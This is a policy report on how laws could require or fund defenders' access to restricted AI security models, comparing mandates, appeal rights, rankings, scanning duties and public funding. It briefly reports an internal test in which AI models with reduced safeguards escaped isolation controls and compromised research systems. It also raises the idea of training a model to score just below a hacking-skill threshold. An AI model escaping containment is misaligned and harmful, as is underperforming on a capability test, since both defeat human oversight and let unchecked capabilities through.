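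Companies also have to consider the legal risk of sharing a report. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cites a lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 Act may protect the bank, but in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) the law firm Wiley advises companies to check whether the Act covers everything they do through Gold Eagle and whether Gold Eagle's terms of participation fill any gaps. A senior official told reporters at the launch that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, but Congress has extended the Act only a few months at a time.

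As of early December, the government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped repair. In August, Moussouris had asked the government to record a baseline, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had made a difference.

### Could findings and patches replace access to the model?

For widely used software, sharing a model's findings could mostly replace sharing the model, because one repair by the maker protects every customer who installs it. Sharing findings is also less dangerous, since a leaked report exposes only the flaws it describes.

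Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI can now turn a newly published flaw into an exploit within minutes, which makes the timing of the warning more important. An organisation that takes a week to test a patch is exposed for most of that week. Microsoft's program may offer a partial remedy, because a firewall maker that is told a few days early can block the attack for customers who have not yet installed the patch, even if they don't know about the flaw. The firewall maker does not need the model to do this.

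How well sharing works depends on where the weakness is:

| Where the weakness is | Who can deal with it | Are shared findings and patches enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A common product that its maker still supports | The maker, then every user | Usually |
| A product that its maker has abandoned | Users, by isolating or replacing it | A warning helps, but there will be no patch |
| One organisation's settings or passwords | That organisation or its contractor | Only as general advice |
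| One organisation's own code | Its own programmers | No, because nobody else has searched it |

Sharing systems don't help with flaws in a bank's own programs, because nobody else will come across those flaws and report them. Somebody has to search the code, with either a restricted model or a weaker public one. A supplier or the model's developer could do this as a service, but the bank would have to let an outsider examine some of its most sensitive programs. The bank may also have to repeat the search whenever its programmers change the code.

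Sharing vulnerability information also leaves the choice of what to search to the people who have the model. They will start with their own products and with famous open-source programs. A tax program used in one country, or the control software in a few hundred water plants, may go unsearched for a long time, even if its maker would gladly fix any reported flaw.

Some defensive work produces no shareable findings. When intruders are inside a company's network, its staff may need help analyzing an unfamiliar malicious program or tracing what the intruders have accessed, and they need answers about their own machines within hours. A clearinghouse could tell them that other companies had seen the same program, but they would still need a capable model, or a contractor who has one, to examine their own network.

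## What could a mandate require, and what would each version cost?

A law on access could require as little as a letter explaining a refusal, or as much as regular scans of every water plant in the country. Regulators have six main options. They could leave the choice to developers; make developers publish their criteria, explain refusals and face appeals; require equal terms for everyone in a defined class; rank applicants; require developers to share findings or run a scanning service; or buy access and expert help with public money. Only equal terms, ranking, and the duty to share findings or run scans are access mandates, because the other options wouldn't force a developer to supply anyone. No government was publicly known to have enacted such a mandate by early December 2026.

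The table gives the most natural version of each design. A legislature could choose other starting and end points.

| Design | Who has the duty | Who pays | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | Nobody | Customers, or the developer through credits | When the developer chooses | When the developer chooses |
| Criteria, reasons and appeal | The developer and a review body | The developer, plus a small public budget | When an organisation applies | When the model goes on general sale |
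| Equal terms within a class | The developer | Each recipient, at the same price | When the first member of the class gets access | When the model goes on general sale |
| Regulator's ranking | The regulator ranks and the developer supplies | Recipients, plus a public budget for the ranking | When a model passes a test of hacking skill | When free models catch up |
| Findings or a scanning service | The developer, and perhaps users who find flaws | The developer, or recipients through a capped fee | When anyone uses the model for security work | When public models can do the same scan |
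| Public funding with expert help | A public agency | Taxpayers | When the legislature provides money | When the money runs out |

### Leaving the choice to developers

Without a mandate, defenders get what developers decide to offer. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships through Daybreak, its programme for verified defenders. It aimed to have recipients use the subsidised access within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists water and electricity operators, local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers as priority recipients. OpenAI had already approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. It also began a pilot with the information-sharing centre for state and local governments to train a first group of public bodies and water systems.

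Organisations that cannot run a model themselves may get access to one through a product or service they already buy. In August, OpenAI expanded a programme that builds its models into security firms' products and services (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). By early September, its partners were offering more than 35 such products and services.

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment works out at $2 billion a year, about 100 times what the main bill in Congress would authorise for similar help. But OpenAI sets the prices used to value the access, so the offer probably costs it much less than $1 billion. Nobody can enforce the promise, and the subsidised access may run out by about March 2027. OpenAI made the promise a few weeks after attacks on American water systems, when helping utilities was good publicity. Utilities that build their work around Daybreak may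 later become paying customers, but developers have less reason to keep helping towns that have no money to spend.

Developers deal with misuse under their own rules and can suspend a customer immediately. The law gives them no reason to delay or hide a model, but it also doesn't help applicants they turn away.

Many companies would like to keep the system voluntary. More than 150 organisations in security, technology, infrastructure, finance and AI support OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from late August. It asks AI companies to provide access, funding and hands-on support, and governments to pay for the defence of essential services and speed up trusted access programmes. It does not propose a legal duty to provide access. Some of its supporters sell the products that governments would be paying for.

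### Reasons and a right of appeal

A law could let the developer decide who gets access but require it to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, explain each refusal and accept an outside review. Anthropic already publishes criteria and target times, so it would mainly need to add the explanations and the review.

Reviewing appeals would be cheap but hard to do quickly. Suppose 2,000 organisations apply, the developer refuses 1,800, and a fifth of those appeal. If each of the 360 appeals takes ten hours, reviewers need 3,600 hours, about what two people work in a year. But a decision after a year would be useless, because a restricted model's lead over free models lasts about five months. Finishing every appeal within a month would take about 24 reviewers, who would then have little to do until the next model appeared.

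The law also has to say what happens if somebody misses a deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) addresses this for government testing of new models. If CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The same rule would be dangerous for access requests, because an impostor could get in by applying when the queue was long. A safer default would be to give applicants a scan of their systems while they wait for the developer's decision.

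If reviewers can only make a developer reconsider, the developer keeps control over who uses its model, and a mistaken appeal decision cannot let in a criminal. If reviewers can order the developer to admit an applicant, the law becomes an access mandate for that applicant. Either way, a developer might avoid the procedure by inviting partners instead of taking applications, as Anthropic did with most of Project Glasswing in April. The law would therefore have to let organisations request access even if the developer doesn't take applications.

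An appeal mainly helps well-secured organisations that a developer overlooked or treated unfairly. Sensible published criteria would still exclude a water utility without security staff, so an appeal would not help it.

### Two hundred places for two thousand applicants

Equal terms and ranking can produce very different lists of who gets access. Suppose 2,000 organisations apply to use a restricted model, and the developer can safely admit 200. The applicants are 100 major software suppliers, 900 mid-sized firms and 1,000 small utilities.

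Suppose 100 software suppliers, 900 mid-sized firms and 1,000 utilities apply for 200 places to use an AI security model. If the law puts all the applicants in one class and requires equal terms, the developer can avoid favouritism by holding a lottery, which would admit on average 10 suppliers, 90 mid-sized firms and 100 utilities. But if a utility runs software from five of the suppliers, the chance that none of the five wins a place is about 0.9^5, or 59%, so the utility will probably get no repairs from them that depend on the model. And if only one utility in ten has staff who can use the model, about 90 of the 100 places that go to utilities will achieve almost nothing.

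A regulator could instead rank applicants by how many others depend on them, and admit all 100 suppliers first. All five of the utility's suppliers could then search their products. The remaining 100 places would go to the other applicants with the most dependents, probably mid-sized firms such as payment processors and hospital software companies. A utility that serves 15,000 people would probably not get a place, either for this model or the next, because the ranking would hardly change. A lottery would give it a new chance with the next model.

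The regulator might also count the customers an applicant could protect by running the model on their behalf. If 40 of the mid-sized firms are security companies that can each look after 25 utilities, admitting those 40 after the suppliers would cover all 1,000 utilities and leave 60 places for other mid-sized firms.

| Rule | Suppliers | Mid-sized firms | Utilities | Mainly protects | Mainly neglects |
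|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery (average) | 10 | 90 | 100 | A random tenth of each group | Customers of the 90 suppliers left out |
| Ranking by dependents | 100 | Most of the other 100 | Few or none | Everyone who uses common software | Utilities' own settings and old equipment |
| Suppliers, then security companies | 100 | 100, including 40 security companies | None directly, 1,000 as customers | Users of common software, and utilities | The own programs of 800 mid-sized firms |

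All three rules admit 200 organisations, so at the same leak rate they have the same chance of at least one leak. But if the list includes security companies, one break-in could expose 25 utilities at once.

In April, Anthropic gave access first to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco, much as the ranking by dependents would have done. A regulator's ranking would therefore change little for the largest suppliers, but it could change more for security companies that serve utilities and for important foreign firms that the developer had left until later.

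The equal-terms design depends heavily on how the law defines the class. If the class is "major software suppliers", all 100 of them get access and the other 1,900 applicants have no claim to it. A mid-sized firm would then lobby legislators to count as a supplier, much as excluded organisations lobbied Anthropic in the spring. The definition would also have to include a minimum security standard, or a badly protected member could demand access.

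A developer can also satisfy an equal-treatment rule by giving nobody access. If it must give every large bank in the EU the model on the same day, it may wait until the slowest bank has passed its checks. The law could limit such delays by requiring the developer to give each bank access within, say, two weeks of that bank meeting the standard.

Ranking is harder for the regulator because it needs to know who depends on whom, and applicants have a strong incentive to exaggerate. It could start from existing lists of critical operators, but those often leave out the small software maker whose product runs in every water plant. Counting dependents also doesn't show whether an applicant can use the tool safely, which is a separate question in the differential access method.

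Both designs take away some of the developer's freedom to choose its customers. The list might include a direct competitor that wants to train its own model on the answers, so the law would have to let the developer forbid such training. It would also have to let the developer suspend a recipient immediately on signs of an attack and justify the suspension afterwards, because an intruder could otherwise continue the attack while the parties disputed the suspension.

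### A duty to scan or to share findings

A scanning duty could give named kinds of organisation, such as water companies, hospitals and the makers of their equipment, a legal right to the scans that Anthropic already offers. Such a duty avoids the shortage of places, because recipients do not need their own accounts.

If one scan of a utility's systems used $5,000 of computing, scanning 1,000 utilities four times a year would cost $20 million a year. The developer could pay for this itself or charge utilities a capped fee. If the cap were far below the cost, the developer would be tempted to use a cheaper model or serve utilities last. The law would therefore have to specify the service, for instance a scan by the same model that the developer's partners use, within 30 days of a request.

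A duty to scan everything and send every result would add to the backlog of recipients who already cannot keep up with repairs, such as many open-source maintainers. The duty would work better if it started only at the recipient's request and the recipient could pause it.

The main danger is that someone requests a scan of a system they do not own. The developer can require requesters to prove they control the system, for example by placing a code it has chosen on the server, and can send the report only to a contact it has verified. A careless scan could also stop a running pump, so for industrial equipment it would be safer to examine copies of the software and settings, or to send a technician.

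Regulators could separately require users of restricted models to report the flaws they find in other companies' software. A bank that finds a flaw in a common database program, for example, would have to tell the program's maker within a fixed time. This would cost the bank little, but strict penalties for late reports might lead it to stop searching other companies' software, or to avoid confirming what it suspects. The bank would be less likely to stop searching if the deadline started only once it had confirmed the flaw, and if it had to tell only whoever can repair it. Limiting reports in this way would also avoid creating a government store of unpatched flaws like the one that China's reporting rule feeds.

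### Public money and expert help

The best-developed American proposal would have the government buy access for operators that cannot afford it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 12 August 2026 and introduced it on 21 September, with two Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to run a pilot through CISA. Operators of critical infrastructure could apply for technical help and free use of AI that the department had bought. Non-profit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would have priority.

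According to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026), the bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Because the duty falls on the department, a developer could still refuse to sell, although Gottheimer presents the bill as support for what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already doing.

The $100 million would help only a small share of operators. If a scan and some weeks of expert help cost $50,000 per operator, the money would cover 2,000 operators over five years. The United States has roughly 150,000 public water systems, including schools and campsites with their own supply, so even if all the money went to water systems, it would reach little more than 1% of them.

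The attacks that prompted the bill show what kind of help those systems need. In late July, hackers hit about 30 water systems in Minnesota within 48 hours, and the attacks then spread to other states. In Cape May County, New Jersey, staff had to turn valves and run pumps by hand. The Minnesota city of Braham shut down its well and treatment plant for several hours. *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, reports that the attackers found pumps and treatment equipment connected directly to the internet, logged in, and locked out the operators.

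An engineer could have stopped such an attack without AI by taking those pumps off the internet. Gottheimer's office also cites CISA's finding that more than one in ten water systems had a critical vulnerability, and that over 80% of these vulnerabilities involved software flaws discovered before 2017. Utilities don't need a restricted model to find flaws that have been public for nine years. The technical help in the bill may therefore protect small utilities more than the AI would, but CISA may struggle to provide that help. Gottheimer's office says the agency has lost almost a third of its workforce since President Trump took office. A second Gottheimer bill, the Securing Our Critical Infrastructure Act, would create a CISA service to warn small and medium water and electric utilities of active threats and help them respond.

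The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director is running a pilot to help water systems in Texas, with companies volunteering their security and AI services. Starks reports that critics say the pilot has no significant budget. If a company loses interest, a Texas utility can't require it to keep helping, so the pilot is closer to having no mandate than to publicly funded access.

Public buying gives developers a reason to serve small operators, because each one becomes a paying customer. But if an agency depends on a single supplier, that supplier could charge too much. Letting operators choose among several approved services would keep prices down. The agency could run the accounts and check each operator, while the developer kept the right to suspend a login that a criminal had taken over.

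### How a duty could change the timing of releases

Each possible rule for when the duty starts or ends leaves the developer a way to escape it. If the duty starts when outsiders first get restricted access, the developer can keep the model for its own staff, and no defender gets it. If it ends when the model goes on general sale, the developer can free itself by selling the model early with weaker safeguards, which would help attackers. If it starts when the model passes a test of hacking skill, the developer may delay the test or train the model to score just below the threshold.

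A government test is the hardest of these to avoid, if it also covers models that only the developer's own staff use. Such models can already do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal security test in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's earlier June blueprint would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory only before public release. But certified outside assessors would also periodically examine powerful models that companies use internally, which could bring a hidden model to a regulator's attention.

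A heavier burden would also make developers more likely to delay releasing a model. A company with billions of dollars in yearly sales is unlikely to delay a release to avoid paying $20 million for scanning, but it might well delay one if the law made it give 2,000 organisations, some of them competitors, a version without safeguards.

A duty to supply a particular model can end once a free model performs as well. A duty to provide expert help should last longer, because attackers can use the free model too and a small utility still has nobody to run it.

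### What lawmakers have proposed

None of the main proposals would compel a developer to supply defenders:

| Proposal | Closest design | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Public funding with expert help | They may sell to the government | Introduced in September, not enacted |
| White House pilot in Texas | No mandate | They may volunteer services | Announced by September |
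| OpenAI's June blueprint | No mandate | Compulsory testing, but no government power to block a release | Company proposal |
| OpenAI's October blueprint for cyber defenders | Public support for defenders | Compulsory security standards | Company proposal |
| European Commission's access Blueprint | Published criteria | No new obligations | Due by the end of 2026 |
| AI kill switch bill | None of the six | The government could order a shutdown | Proposed in July, not enacted |

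OpenAI's October blueprint asks governments to give defenders access to advanced AI, but the requirements it describes are about security. Developers, users, and companies that host or offer models would all have to secure the systems they control. This would make a leak less likely, but it would not give a defender such as a hospital any right to use a model.

The kill switch bill would let the government cut off supply rather than require it. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The June export order showed that a shutdown can also cut off defenders, so such a law would need an exception for hospitals and utilities that rely on the model.

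Other bills would support defence indirectly. One from October combines federal guidance against distillation with a plan to bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A House bill that would also override state AI laws includes $300 million for CAISI over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The bill would have CISA give grants to American developers of critical open-source software. Those grants could do more for repairs than wider access would, because they might pay for maintainers' time. Any of these bills that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

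Political interest is growing. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's AI task force, to start a national effort against AI-enabled attacks. They warned that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). On 2 December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new security rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Stricter rules on developers' own security could pass without giving defenders any right of access to those developers' models.

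The EU's AI Act gives officials a right to evaluate models, but it doesn't extend a right of use to defenders. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, puts security and reporting duties on essential services and some of their technology suppliers, but does not specify whom AI developers must supply. Competition law could occasionally force a dominant company to do business with another party, but only case by case.

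An American president might try to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. The Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritize orders needed for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The government could place such an order for Mythos on behalf of power companies. But the rules under the Act let a company reject an order for something it does not normally supply, and a developer could argue that this covers a restricted version or a new scanning service. No such order for civilian defenders has become public.

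### The influenza framework

Governments and companies sometimes agree before an emergency who will get scarce supplies. One example is the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which World Health Organization (WHO) member states adopted in 2011. It grew out of a dispute over H5N1 bird flu. In 2007 Indonesia was withholding virus samples from WHO, after a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia objected that poor countries supplied the viruses but could not afford the vaccines made from them.

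Under the framework, countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic with a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. Companies that use the network together pay about $28 million a year, half of its running costs. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer that wants samples must also sign a contract with WHO and accept at least two of six commitments. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

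Several of these terms would suit restricted AI models. The manufacturer makes its promise before anyone knows which virus will spread, so nobody has to negotiate during the emergency. The share comes from current production, so poor countries don't have to wait until rich ones have finished buying. The manufacturer can also choose commitments it is able to fulfil. An AI developer might similarly choose to reserve places for essential services, run scans for them, or license a security company to run the scans.

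A 10% share would reach few utilities if it gave them access directly. In the earlier example, it would reserve 20 of the 200 places for 1,000 utilities. If those 20 places instead went to security companies that each looked after 25 utilities, they would reach 500 utilities.

The framework also depends on manufacturers signing in exchange for virus samples, but a small utility has nothing comparable to offer an AI developer. A government could offer public contracts, classified information about threats or help with testing in return for a reserved share. Few governments outside the United States and the EU have that much to offer. A model's launch also has no agreed trigger like the declaration of a pandemic, so the contract would have to name a test and who would run it.

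The vaccine promises apply only to influenza, so they did not cover Covid-19 vaccines, and no influenza pandemic has tested them since 2011. A company may also be able to design a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence without taking a sample, in which case it may never have to make such a promise. Vaccine doses are also easier to give away than a hacking tool, because nobody can use them to attack another hospital.

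A government can also stop a company from keeping its promise. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, Australia made the vaccine manufacturer CSL meet Australian needs before exporting doses to the United States. If Anthropic had promised European hospitals a tenth of its places, the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 would have barred it from admitting them without a licence.
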